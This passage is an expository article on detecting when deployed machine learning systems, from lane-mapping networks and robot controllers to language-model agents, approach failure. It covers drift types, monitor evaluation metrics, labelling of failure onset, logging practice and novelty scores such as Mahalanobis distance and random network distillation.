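# Detecting when a deployed machine learning system is approaching failure

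## What it means for a system to approach failure

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data, and after deployment the conditions it meets begin to differ from that data. Failure monitoring means watching a deployed system's records for signs that it is moving into conditions where it performs badly. These records, called telemetry, consist of inputs, outputs, internal states, actions, timings and, if collected, later outcomes. The systems range from credit-scoring models to robot arms, self-driving cars and language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps by calling software tools.

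Ordinary software monitoring tracks availability, response times and error messages. A machine learning model can get worse without affecting any of these. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, describes such silent failures, in which the system stays up and returns technically valid responses while their quality falls.

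Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made the company's coding tool worse for some users, even though it kept responding throughout. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second had a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The third told the model to write less. Users complained, but Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their complaints from normal variation, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Finding the cause of the bug took over a week, although routine telemetry showed the repeated cache misses it produced. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

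The company could have plotted the error rate if it had known the correct answer to every request. These answers, called labels, often arrive late or never. A lender waits months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* treats both late and missing labels as realistic conditions for a monitor, and *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that teams often lack timely labels to tell whether a change in their data is harmful.

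It is unclear how common silent failure is. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, but incidents that reach the courts and the press are a skewed sample. One of the paper's leading examples, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, did not involve machine learning.

### Density and failure regions

Without labels, a monitor has to judge a new state by comparing it with earlier ones. Many monitors compare latent representations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally for its inputs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reads 6,144 such numbers at every step of a vision-language-action model, a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. If the model gives similar situations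 nearby vectors, the distance between two vectors can be used to estimate how similar the situations are.

The density at a point is the number of reference records per unit of volume around it. Reference records come from the training data or from an earlier period when the system worked well. A failure region is a part of the space where the system fails much more often than elsewhere. Such regions can be small. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring, observes that failures often occur in local subsets of the input space, where a global metric misses them.

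The density of inputs in a region does not determine how often the model fails there. The model may never have learned to handle a common kind of input, and it may still work well on rare ones.

### Three claims a warning can make

An alarm can mean that the present state is unusual, that it resembles past failures, or that the run (one complete attempt at a task) is heading for failure. A toy case shows how one of these can be true without the others.

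Suppose a robot arm moves cups from a table to a shelf, and its latent representation has only two numbers, so that every state is a point on a sheet of paper. The reference data hold 1,000 states. Of these, 700 crowd around (0, 0), where the arm handles china cups, and 2% of them come from runs that failed. The other 300 crowd around (4, 0), where it handles glasses, and 40% of them come from failed runs. The neighbourhood of (4, 0) is thus a failure region, and a dense one. Now take three new runs:

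| Run | Latest state | Reference states nearby | Share from failed runs | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 6) | 0 | none to count | The tablecloth is new; the arm delivers the cup |
| B | (4, 0) | 300 | 40% | The arm has a firm grip on a glass and delivers it |
| C | (0, 0) | 700 | 2% | The arm has circled the cup for 60 steps and runs out of time |

Run A is unusual, but it doesn't resemble past failures and isn't heading for one. Run B resembles past failures, but its state is common and the run ends well. Run C is heading for failure, but only the sequence of its states shows this, because each state on its own looks like hundreds of states from good runs.

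*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that anomaly detectors trigger on any novel situation, including those the robot's controller can handle. A novelty score rises as a state gets less like the reference data, and it uses no failure labels. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) therefore describes its score as a measure of "representation novelty, not a failure probability".

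Novelty and failure are still often related. Advani and colleagues tested LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from a car's cameras, and measured how well different scores ranked its bad frames above its good ones. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the network's overhead-view features, a novelty score reached 0.729, and a probe (a small model trained on the same features with failure labels) reached 0.773. The gap was wider on the camera features, at 0.679 against 0.753. Novelty therefore carried a good deal of the information about failure in this network, but it may not in another.

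Showing that a system's current state resembles past failures requires records of those failures, which can be hard to get. Römer and colleagues argue that provoking failures to record them may endanger a robot and its surroundings, and that a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. A monitor that relies only on closeness to known failures has no basis for flagging a new kind of failure.

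Römer and colleagues define the claim about where a run is heading as a prediction, based on the steps so far, of whether the controller would fail to complete the task if it continued until the time limit. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses separate components for the present and the future. One estimates risk from the current state. The other forecasts the representation that a proposed action would lead to and estimates the risk there before the robot acts.

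Detecting a failure that has already begun is less ambitious than predicting one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes *Sentinel*, a monitor that aims to detect robot failures as they occur by looking for erratic movements and a lack of progress. This may still be soon enough to limit the damage, but it gives no advance warning.

### Inputs, runs and traffic

Whoever designs a warning must also decide whether it applies to a single input, a whole run, or all of the traffic. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation for DataEval, a software library for checking data, distinguishes scoring individual samples from drift detection, which uses a statistical test to compare a whole batch with reference data. A batch with a few strange inputs can pass the test because the ordinary ones dilute them. A batch can also fail because the mix of ordinary inputs has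 changed. For example, if night-time images rise from 10% to 30% of a camera's traffic, none of the images is of a new kind, but the model's average error may rise.

Agent runs need their own monitor because their steps depend on one another. Naveed and colleagues note that an agent's final response can hide loops, unnecessary tool calls, or an unsafe action that led to a correct answer. A system can also make a mistake at one step and correct it at the next.

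A problem can look more than ten times larger when it is measured by users affected instead of requests affected. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing bug that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, which the company attributes partly to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes.

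### What a monitor of inputs can and cannot detect

Write X for the input and Y for the correct output. The usual taxonomy names three ways in which the deployed system's world can depart from its training data:

- Covariate shift: the inputs P(X) change while the relation P(Y | X) stays the same, as when fog reaches a camera whose training images were clear.
- Label shift: the frequencies of the correct outputs P(Y) change while P(X | Y), the look of each class, stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change.
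- Concept drift: the relation P(Y | X) changes, in the pure case with P(X) unchanged, as when applicants with the same finances begin to default more often.

Terminology for drift varies. The 2023 survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* calls a change in P(X) virtual drift and a change in P(Y | X) real drift.

A monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect pure concept drift, in which the correct answers change but the input distribution P(X) does not. The distribution of any statistic T(X) the monitor computes depends only on P(X), so drift of this kind leaves it unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and confirms it in two domains, where pure concept drift left every proxy metric exactly unchanged. The argument also covers monitors of a model's latent representations and outputs, because a fixed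 model computes both from X.

Two facts limit this result. First, changes in the relation often occur together with changes in the inputs. Unsupervised detectors rely on this assumption, according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts cases where both change as detectable. Second, in runs with several steps, later inputs show the effects of earlier actions. If a new kind of glass is more slippery than it looks, the first image of it may contain no warning, but an image taken after the arm drops it will.

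Detecting a change in the inputs does not show that the model is performing worse, either. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that some shifts degrade a model's performance and others do not. The taxonomy also leaves out faults like those Anthropic described, where the software around the model changed but users' requests and the right answers could stay the same.

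### Measuring a monitor on ten runs

Most monitors that watch a run produce a failure score at every step, a number that rises with the estimated risk and need not be a probability. They raise an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold. Builders can set the threshold by hand or with a method such as conformal prediction, which uses the scores of earlier runs to limit false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues place the onset of failure at the point where a robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone needs to step in.

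Here are ten invented runs, ranked by their highest score, with the threshold at 0.60:

| Run | Outcome | Highest score | Alarm at step | Onset at step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failed | 0.95 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | succeeded | 0.85 | 22 | – | – |
| 3 | failed | 0.75 | 46 | 40 | −6 |
| 4 | failed | 0.70 | 52 | 60 | 8 |
| 5 | succeeded | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| 6 | succeeded | 0.45 | – | – | – |
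| 7 | failed | 0.40 | – | 35 | – |
| 8 | succeeded | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| 9 | succeeded | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| 10 | succeeded | 0.10 | – | – | – |

Lead time is the onset minus the alarm. The alarm in run 3 comes six steps too late to prevent anything. The other measures that depend on the threshold are these:

- The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs with an alarm: 1 of 6, or 17%.
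- The true-positive rate is the share of failed runs with an alarm at any time: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- The early true-positive rate counts only alarms no later than the onset: 2 of 4, or 50%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that belong to failed runs: 3 of 4, or 75%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one failed and one successful run, and the failed run scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

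Average precision is computed by going down the ranking, taking the share of failures among the runs so far at each failure, and averaging these shares. If the failures are ranked 1, 3, 4 and 7, the shares are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, and their mean is 0.75. A random ranking would score roughly the share of failures in the data, here 0.40, so an average precision means little without that share. When Advani and colleagues raised the map error threshold for failure from 0.3 to 0.75 metres, the share of failed frames fell from 80% to 14%. An average precision of 0.5 would be worse than guessing at the 0.3 metre threshold but a strong result at 0.75 metres.

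AUROC on the highest scores also doesn't account for when those scores occur. If every score in the table came 25 steps later, with the peaks still inside the runs, AUROC would remain 0.79, but the early true-positive rate would fall to zero. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore measure the area under the curve of early true-positive rate against false-positive rate. They end the curve at a false-positive rate of 40% because they consider a detector impractical beyond that.

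A detector's ranking can also depend on whether it is scored per run or per time step. *FailureSpot* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, reports AUROC both ways. Its detector had the highest AUROC on all three robot controllers when scored per time step, but did slightly worse than a rival on one of them, OpenVLA, when scored per run.

Early detection rates also depend on the judgement of whoever marked the onset of failure. The annotators for *SAFE* (2025), another robot failure detector, marked when they would have taken over control. For runs that looked plausible but ran out of time, they put the onset at the end, so any alarm in such a run counts as early.

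The positive predictive value, finally, depends on how often the system fails. With π for the share of runs that fail, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

In the table, π is 40%, far higher than most operators would tolerate in service. If the same monitor, with the same two rates, were used on a system that fails in 1% of its runs, the positive predictive value would drop from 75% to about 4%, or one real failure in every 23 alarms.

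## Defining failure and choosing what to record

How often a system fails depends on what its builders count as a failure, and they have to define failure before they can build or judge a monitor. Every rate in the table of ten runs came from the column that labels each run as failed or successful. A probe needs these labels as its training target. A novelty score can be computed without labels, but checking whether high scores coincide with failures requires labels for some of the inputs or runs.

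### Why a dataset score cannot serve as a label

Many fields already have a standard quality score, such as mean average precision in object detection and lane mapping. To compute it, an evaluator pools the predictions from all test images, ranks them by confidence, calculates the average precision for each class, and takes the mean over classes. This score describes the whole dataset, but a monitor in a moving car has to judge the current frame. For that, it needs examples of good and bad frames.

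Average precision can be computed separately for each frame, and Advani and colleagues cite earlier work on object detection that labelled frames this way. They object that for lane maps this score combines missed lanes, false detections, confidence ranking and geometric accuracy in one number. Suppose a frame has two true lanes, and the network draws one correctly and the other too far from its true position to count. If the correct lane has the higher confidence, the average precision is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If the misplaced lane has the higher confidence, the correct one ranks second and the score drops to (1/2 + 0)/2 = 0.25, although the map is the same. A network that draws one lane correctly and misses the other also scores 0.5.

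For LaneSegNet, a lane-mapping network, Advani and colleagues measured how far the predicted lanes lay from the true ones. They kept predictions with a confidence of at least 0.30 that lay within 25 metres of the car. A matching algorithm paired each true lane with at most one predicted lane, and they discarded pairs that were 3 metres or more apart. For each remaining pair, they placed 100 points along the centre line and along each boundary, then computed the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from the points on one line to the nearest points on the other, taken in both directions. A frame's score is the mean distance over its pairs, and a score above 0.5 metres counts as a failure.

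This definition doesn't count missed or invented lanes, as the paper acknowledges, and a frame with no accepted pair drops out of the data. A worse map can get a better score. Suppose the matching distance and the Chamfer distance are equal, and one lane is 0.3 metres off while another is 2.9 metres off. The mean is 1.6 metres, which is clearly a failure. If the second lane were 3.1 metres off, its pair would no longer count, the mean would fall to 0.3 metres, and the frame would pass.

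The 0.5-metre limit is also a choice. The network's mean error over the 4,439 validation frames was also 0.50 metres. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.75 metres cuts the share of frames counted as failures from 80.4% to 13.8%, or from about 3,570 frames to 610.

Moving the limit had little effect on how well the probe that combined camera and overhead-view features ranked the frames. Without retraining, its AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.78 over the whole range. Positive predictive value changes far more. It would fall from 95% at 0.3 metres to 42% at 0.75 metres if the monitor from the ten-run table kept the same two error rates.

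### Alternative definitions for a planner

A limit is easier to defend if it is based on the harm an error causes. Advani and colleagues tried several definitions of failure for VAD, a network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds. They compared its plans with what a human driver did in the same recorded scene.

| A frame counts as a failure if the planned path | Share of eligible frames |
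|---|---|
| is more than 2 m from the driver's path on average, or adds a collision | 31.37% |
| is more than 1 m ahead of or behind the driver after 3 s | 79.2% |
| is more than 1 m to the side of the driver's path after 3 s | 31.5% |
| comes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 12.78% |
| touches the road boundary at a moment when the driver's path does not | 15.26% |

Measuring distance from the driver's path counts harmless differences as failures. A planner that brakes slightly earlier than the driver will soon be more than a metre behind. The share of sideways errors also rose with the curvature of the path, from 24.7% on nearly straight paths to 52.5% on strongly curved ones. The failure rate would therefore rise if a fleet moved from motorways to mountain roads, even with the same planner.

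Clearance and boundary contact are closer to actual harm, but they are still proxies, because the car never drove the planned path and the other road users in the recording could not react to it. Clearance was also much harder to predict. A probe on the planner's internal features had an AUROC of 0.705 for clearance, compared with 0.868 for a mean distance of more than 2 metres from the driver's path. A team that chooses the definition of failure its monitor predicts best could end up predicting disagreement with a driver even though it cares about collisions.

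### Failure onset and failure mode

A label for a whole run also needs a time, because an alarm is only useful if it comes early enough. Podolinsky and colleagues gave each failed robot run an onset and a failure mode, meaning the kind of mistake responsible. The annotator was Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that can process video, and it worked in three passes:

1. It took the whole video and returned a failure mode and an approximate time.
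2. It took a slowed-down clip around that time and narrowed the onset to a single frame.
3. It described each three-second window in a few words, which the researchers used to give their probe some information about what the robot was doing.

The rules used for the robot failure detector *SAFE* determine when failure begins in runs without a single clear mistake. Labelling cost about one cent per failed run and less than $50 in total.

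The table gives the ten modes and their shares for one of the controllers, GR00T-N1.7, in the LIBERO-X simulation and on a real robot arm.

| Failure mode | Simulation (1,258 failures) | Real robot (254 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the wrong object | 37.0% | 1.2% |
| Gets stuck or makes no progress | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| Takes the right object to the wrong place | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Knocks over, pushes away or drops an object | 10.8% | 9.4% |
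| Places or inserts the object badly | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Never gets a secure grip | 9.0% | 56.7% |
| Fails to open or close a container | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Presses a button or knob without effect | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Works sensibly but runs out of time | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Other | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The simulated failures are a poor guide to the real ones. Choosing the wrong object was the most common mistake in simulation but almost never happened on the real arm, where more than half of the failures were bad grips. The time available for a warning also varies by type of failure. In simulation, wrong-object failures began after 5.8 seconds on average and placement failures after 21.9 seconds.

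The overall failure rates in these tests, 58% in this simulation and 64% on the real arm, are not estimates of the failure rate in ordinary service. The controllers seldom failed on an easier benchmark, so Podolinsky and colleagues blocked part of the camera's view in half the runs to get enough failures.

To train a probe that scores every step, the builder must turn the onset into a label for each step. Suppose a failed run has 100 steps and its onset is at step 60. *SAFE* labels all 100 steps as failure. Podolinsky and colleagues label steps 1 to 60 as failure and leave out the rest, because they want the probe to learn what comes before a mistake, not what the scene looks like afterwards. They also tried labelling only a short window before the onset as failure, such as steps 54 to 60, and the earlier steps as success. In another variant, they labelled every step from the start of that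 window to the end of the run as failure.

### Errors in the labels

The moment of failure is clear when a robot breaks something, but *SAFE* notes that it can be ambiguous for other kinds of failure. Recording a single time can easily hide this ambiguity. *WorldGuide* (2026), a method for teaching robot controllers the boundary between success and failure, also uses a video model to identify when failures occur. It prompts the model to give exactly one time per object, to a tenth of a second, and to give its best estimate when the video is mildly ambiguous. Anyone who uses these times later cannot tell which ones came from ambiguous videos.

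Moving the labeled onset of a failure by a few steps can greatly change a monitor's results. In run 3 of the ten-run table, the onset was labeled at step 40 and the alarm came at step 46. If the annotator had put the onset six steps later, the early true-positive rate would have risen from 50% to 75%. Labels made from video probably put the onset too late for some failures, which makes alarms look earlier than they were. For example, a weakening grip may not be visible until the object moves.

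*FailureGen* (2026), which generates robot failure data, uses models to label the data and adds several checks. Separate review passes test the proposed labels and look for missed events. Disagreements prompt a second check of the images, and a person reviews any cases that remain unresolved. This should catch careless mistakes, but models with the same weakness can produce the same wrong label.

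Five trained researchers labelled *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of people's reactions to a medical robot's mistakes. They used both the videos and the robot's logs, and discussed ambiguous cases. This was easier than working out when a grip went bad, because the experimenters had scripted the failures and used only four types.

Human labelling is affordable if it covers only some of the runs. *FailureSpot* first trains its detector on rough labels and then on marked failure times for 15% of the runs. Adding runs with marked times improved detection substantially more than adding runs with rough labels. A team could therefore have people mark the failure times in a small random sample of runs, use a model to mark the rest, and check how far off the model is by comparing its times with the human ones on the sample.

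Responding to a monitor's alarms can also leave its labels missing or wrong. If an operator stops a robot because of an alarm, nobody learns whether the run would have failed. Naveed and colleagues list corrective action among the reasons correct outcomes are missing in production. The records should therefore include every alarm and intervention, so that later users of the data do not count a rescued run as an ordinary success or the alarm that prompted the rescue as a false alarm.

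### Grouping past failures into regions

A fixed list of failure modes works when the builder knows in advance what can go wrong. For a language model that answers all kinds of questions, it may be better to collect the failures first and then group them. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for questions a model gets wrong and then sorts the failures into modes.

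Their grouping method starts from the observation that questions embedded on their own tend to cluster by topic. Suppose a model gets two questions about train journeys wrong, one because it ignored a time zone and the other because it subtracted incorrectly. Their embeddings will probably be close together. A question about a flight that went wrong because of a time zone will be further away, although it has more in common with the first failure. Huang and colleagues therefore include the error in the embedding:

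1. A language model compares the wrong answer with the correct one and writes a description of the error.
2. An embedding model turns the question and the error description together into one vector.
3. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, finds dense groups of vectors and marks isolated ones as noise.
4. For each cluster, the system selects a few failures near the centre, about three, and some at the edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the model answered correctly.
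5. A language model reads these examples and describes what the failures have in common.

Pairs at the edge, where the model gets one question right and a similar one wrong, keep the description from becoming too broad. If all the central failures involve time zones, the description might be "fails on time zones". If the model got a question with one time zone right but a similar question with two wrong, the description would narrow to "fails when a journey crosses time zones".

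Huang and colleagues report that human evaluation supported the coherence of the resulting modes, but they warn that a cluster may mix several error mechanisms or reflect a spurious correlation. One reason is that the question still contributes to the vector, so unrelated errors on the same topic can end up in one cluster. The error description also covers only what was wrong with the answer, so a wrong date from an outdated source and one from bad arithmetic could have identical descriptions. The clusters are also small, with an average of 11 to 14 failures for each of four models tested. The noise rate, which is the share of failures that belong to no cluster, ranged from 31.7% for Grok-4.1-fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

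A failure region is defined by how often the system fails there, so a cluster of failures isn't enough to identify one. Twelve failures among 20 requests would be alarming, but 12 among 10,000 may only mean that the topic is popular. To tell these cases apart, the builder has to count the successes in the same part of the space, using ordinary traffic. Questions from an automated search can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the search is designed to find failures.

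A live monitor also cannot compute this embedding for a new request, because the error description requires the correct answer. The builder has to translate each cluster into something available when the request arrives, such as a region in the embedding of the question alone, and then check how many successes fall inside it.

### What to record at each layer

A team can detect approaching failure only if it has stored the right records. Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers, each with its own records.

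| Layer | Useful records | Problems they can reveal | Cost and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Feature values, missing fields, data formats, age of the data | Broken data feeds, changed inputs | Summary statistics are cheap; raw values may be personal data |
| Inference | Inputs, outputs, confidence, model version, latent representations | Worse predictions, unusual inputs | Latent representations take up space; prompts can contain private text |
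| Agent steps | Plans, tool calls with their arguments and results, reasoning traces | Loops, invalid calls, unsafe steps | Volume grows with each step; tool results can include users' files |
| Serving | Response times, errors, load, the server used | Overload, misrouted requests | Usually cheap, with little personal content |
| Application | Corrections, complaints, completed tasks, later outcomes | Harm to users or the business | Outcomes arrive late and need a link to the original request |

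None of the 94 sources in the review covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. These gaps make it hard to trace a fault that starts in one layer and appears in another. Anthropic's routing bug, for instance, was in the serving layer, but users noticed it in the answers.

Recording latent representations can quickly use a lot of storage. Podolinsky and colleagues read 6,144 numbers at each step, which take up about 25 kilobytes at four bytes per number. With a step every 0.4 seconds, as in one of their simulations, each robot would produce 220 megabytes per hour. Outputs are usually much smaller, and they predicted failure better than internal features did in the main tests by Advani and colleagues, so it is sensible to start by recording outputs.

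Sampling reduces the amount of data stored but can leave very few failures. If 1% of 100,000 runs fail and the operator keeps a random 1% of all runs, the archive will hold about ten failures. It is better to keep every run with an alarm, complaint or intervention, plus a random sample of the others. The operator must then record the sampling rates, because the share of failures in such an archive is far higher than among all runs.

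Ten of the reviewed sources report privacy as an obstacle. Sending prompts and responses to an outside monitoring service may violate an organisation's privacy rules, and Naveed and colleagues list the safe logging of personal information as an unsolved problem. A team that cannot keep the text of users' requests may still be able to record response times, model versions and tool names, but it will have trouble later working out why an answer was wrong.

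### Keeping related records together

Each record also needs an identifier for the run, scene or source it came from, because records from the same source resemble one another. Suppose a car films a street with worn lane markings, and the network fails on all 40 frames. If a builder randomly assigns 80% of all frames to training and 20% to testing, about 32 frames from this street go into the training set and 8 into the test set. A monitor that has only memorised the look of the street will correctly flag all 8 as failures, but its test score won't show how well it performs on a new street.

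The remedy is to put all records from one scene or source on the same side of the split. Advani and colleagues grouped the lane-mapping frames by source and the planner's frames by scene. They chose the alarm thresholds and fitted the feature scaling on training data alone, because these steps can also leak information about the test set. To estimate the uncertainty of their lane-mapping results, they resampled whole sources. Resampling single frames would have made the results look too precise, because forty nearly identical frames contain much less information than forty independent ones.

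The right group size depends on the kinds of cases the monitor will handle once deployed. Podolinsky and colleagues kept whole runs together to test their probe on new attempts at familiar tasks, and held out entire tasks to test it on unfamiliar ones. In the hardest test, they held out a whole skill, such as stacking or pushing a button. For language models, questions that a search system generated by varying the same original belong in one group. Otherwise, the monitor could match a test question to a near-copy in its training data.

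Larger groups leave fewer independent examples for each purpose. Podolinsky and colleagues held out one of the eight real-robot tasks and divided the remaining runs, which left only 12 to 14 successful runs for setting the alarm threshold.

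## Scoring how unusual an input or internal state is

Because a novelty score needs no failure labels, a team can build one from records of the system working well, and most deployed systems produce plenty of those. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Store the latent representations from successful runs as reference data.
2. Standardise them. For each number in the vector, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that numbers on large scales do not dominate.
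3. Shorten the vectors by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the reference data vary most and keeps only the coordinates along those.
4. Fit a density p(z) to the shortened vectors.
5. Put each new state through the same standardisation and projection, and use its negative log-likelihood, −log p(z), as the novelty score.

PCA makes it feasible to fit a Gaussian density, which needs a covariance matrix containing the variance of every number and the covariance of every pair. That means estimating almost 19 million values for the 6,144 numbers that Podolinsky and colleagues read at each step, but only 8,256 for 128 numbers. The distance formula below also needs the inverse of the estimated matrix, which doesn't exist when there are fewer reference vectors than dimensions.

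Advani and colleagues followed this procedure for the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet, except that their reference data also included training frames the network had mapped badly. They reduced the overhead-view features to 128 coordinates. For the camera features, they fitted a separate projection and density for each of the car's seven cameras and used only the lower half of each image, where the road is. Their simplest summary, which averaged the features over whole images, ranked failures less well, with an AUROC of 0.636.

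### Distances and densities

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state z lies from the mean μ of the reference data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose the successes centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4, because successes often stray 2 units along the first axis and almost never along the second.

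For a Gaussian density in d dimensions, the negative log-likelihood is

−log p(z) = ½ D(z)² + ½ log det Σ + (d/2) log 2π.

In the example, det Σ is 1, so the scores are 2.34 for (2, 0) and 9.84 for (0, 2). The difference of 7.5 means successes are about 1,800 times denser around the first point than around the second.

Standardising would have been enough here, since dividing by the standard deviations 2 and 0.5 also puts the points at distances 1 and 4. The covariance matters when the numbers are correlated. For example, the opening of a robot's gripper and the width of the object it holds might have a correlation of 0.9. If both are standardised, the state (1, 1) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, and the state (1, −1) has one of 4.47. In the second state, the gripper is open wider than average around an object narrower than average, which is rare even though each value is ordinary on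 its own.

A single Gaussian fits badly when the system works in several distinct situations. In the earlier example of the robot arm, 700 states crowd around (0, 0) and 300 around (4, 0). Their mean is (1.2, 0), in the empty gap between the two groups, so the gap would get the lowest novelty score. A Gaussian mixture avoids this by adding several Gaussians together:

p(z) = Σₖ wₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ),

where the weights wₖ sum to 1 and each component N has its own mean and covariance. Advani and colleagues chose between 32 and 64 components with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. They also set the covariances within each component to zero, which leaves far fewer values to estimate.

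The k-nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It is

dₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference vector to z. A ball of this radius contains k of the n reference vectors, so the density at z is roughly k / (n V dₖᵈ), where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Ranking states by dₖ therefore ranks them by estimated density. With k = 1, one bad record among the successes makes everything near it look normal, and a larger k guards against this. The cost is that the monitor has to keep the reference vectors and search them at every step.

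### Flows and random networks

Neural networks can learn densities too complicated for a mixture of Gaussians. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns reference data into Gaussian noise. The density of an input x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is high if the transformed point is typical of the noise. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

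The correction is hard to compute in high dimensions for some flows, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proposed a score without it, called logpZO, in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*. They train a network f to take a random point on the straight line between an observation O and random noise Z, and predict the direction Z − O. For a new observation, one step in the predicted direction gives an estimate of the noise, Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), and the score is ‖Ẑ‖². They reason that this estimate will land where Gaussian noise usually lies if the observation is familiar, and further out if it is unfamiliar.

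With a single step, the score is probably closer to a prediction error than to a density. If the training pairs are random, O carries no information about Z, so the best prediction at the start of the line is the average direction, −O. Ẑ should then be close to zero for familiar observations, and the score would measure how far the network misses that target on unfamiliar ones.

Random network distillation uses a prediction error openly. The builder creates a target network g with random weights and never trains it. A second network f is trained to reproduce the target's outputs on successful runs, and the score is

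s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖.

The network f has learned to match the arbitrary outputs of the target g only near its training data, so a large error between the two can indicate an unfamiliar input. Römer and colleagues apply both networks to the embeddings that the robot's controller already computes, which lets them train on few runs. They make f slightly larger than g so that it can match g well on familiar data. The error is not guaranteed to grow with distance from the reference data, so a builder has to test whether it does.

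### Detecting robot failures without failure data

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for robot arms whose controllers had learned from human demonstrations. Their system, FAIL-Detect, combines a score with an alarm threshold that varies over the run. The four simulated tasks were putting a nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. For their main controller, they set the thresholds using 747 to 989 successful runs per task. They then tested each task on 1,000 normal runs and 2,000 in which the camera jumped 10 centimetres during the run. The tests on real robots, which folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, had only 20 or 50 runs per setting.

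The comparison included two existing methods. PCA-kmeans projects the reference data, groups them into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. STAC draws 256 possible action sequences at each step and measures how much they disagree with those from the step before.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the mean of the true-positive rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, for which chance is 50%. The best-performing score in each setting reached about 76% on average in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These averages are optimistic because a builder has to choose a score before seeing the results. The most consistent score was logpZO, which ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on real robots. PCA-kmeans ranked in the top three in 3 of 16 in simulation and 7 of 12 on real robots. STAC ranked there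 in 9 of 16 in simulation, but its alarms usually came after a typical successful run would have ended. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, which made it too slow for the real robots.

Several of the alarms that Xu and colleagues examined coincided with visible mishaps, such as a nut slipping from the gripper or a hammer falling during the handover. This supports the claim that the score responds to real failures, but it also suggests that the monitor often gives little advance warning.

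Römer and colleagues designed their monitor, FIPER, to ignore novelty that the robot can handle. It raises an alarm only if recent observations are unusual and the controller is uncertain about what to do. To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws a batch of possible action sequences at each step, sorts the planned positions into cells, and computes the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples in a cell. If 16 of 32 samples approach a cup from the left and 16 from the right, with each group in one cell, the entropy is 1 bit. If all 32 land in different cells, it is 5 bits. The variance of the positions could be equally large in both cases, but only the second suggests that the controller has no clear plan.

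The FIPER evaluation covered 1,540 runs of five tasks. Only 40 of these runs were on real robots, where the tasks were to bend a rope into a pretzel shape or push a chair under a table. Each simulated task had 50 successful runs for training and calibration, and each real one had 10. The table averages the results over the five tasks.

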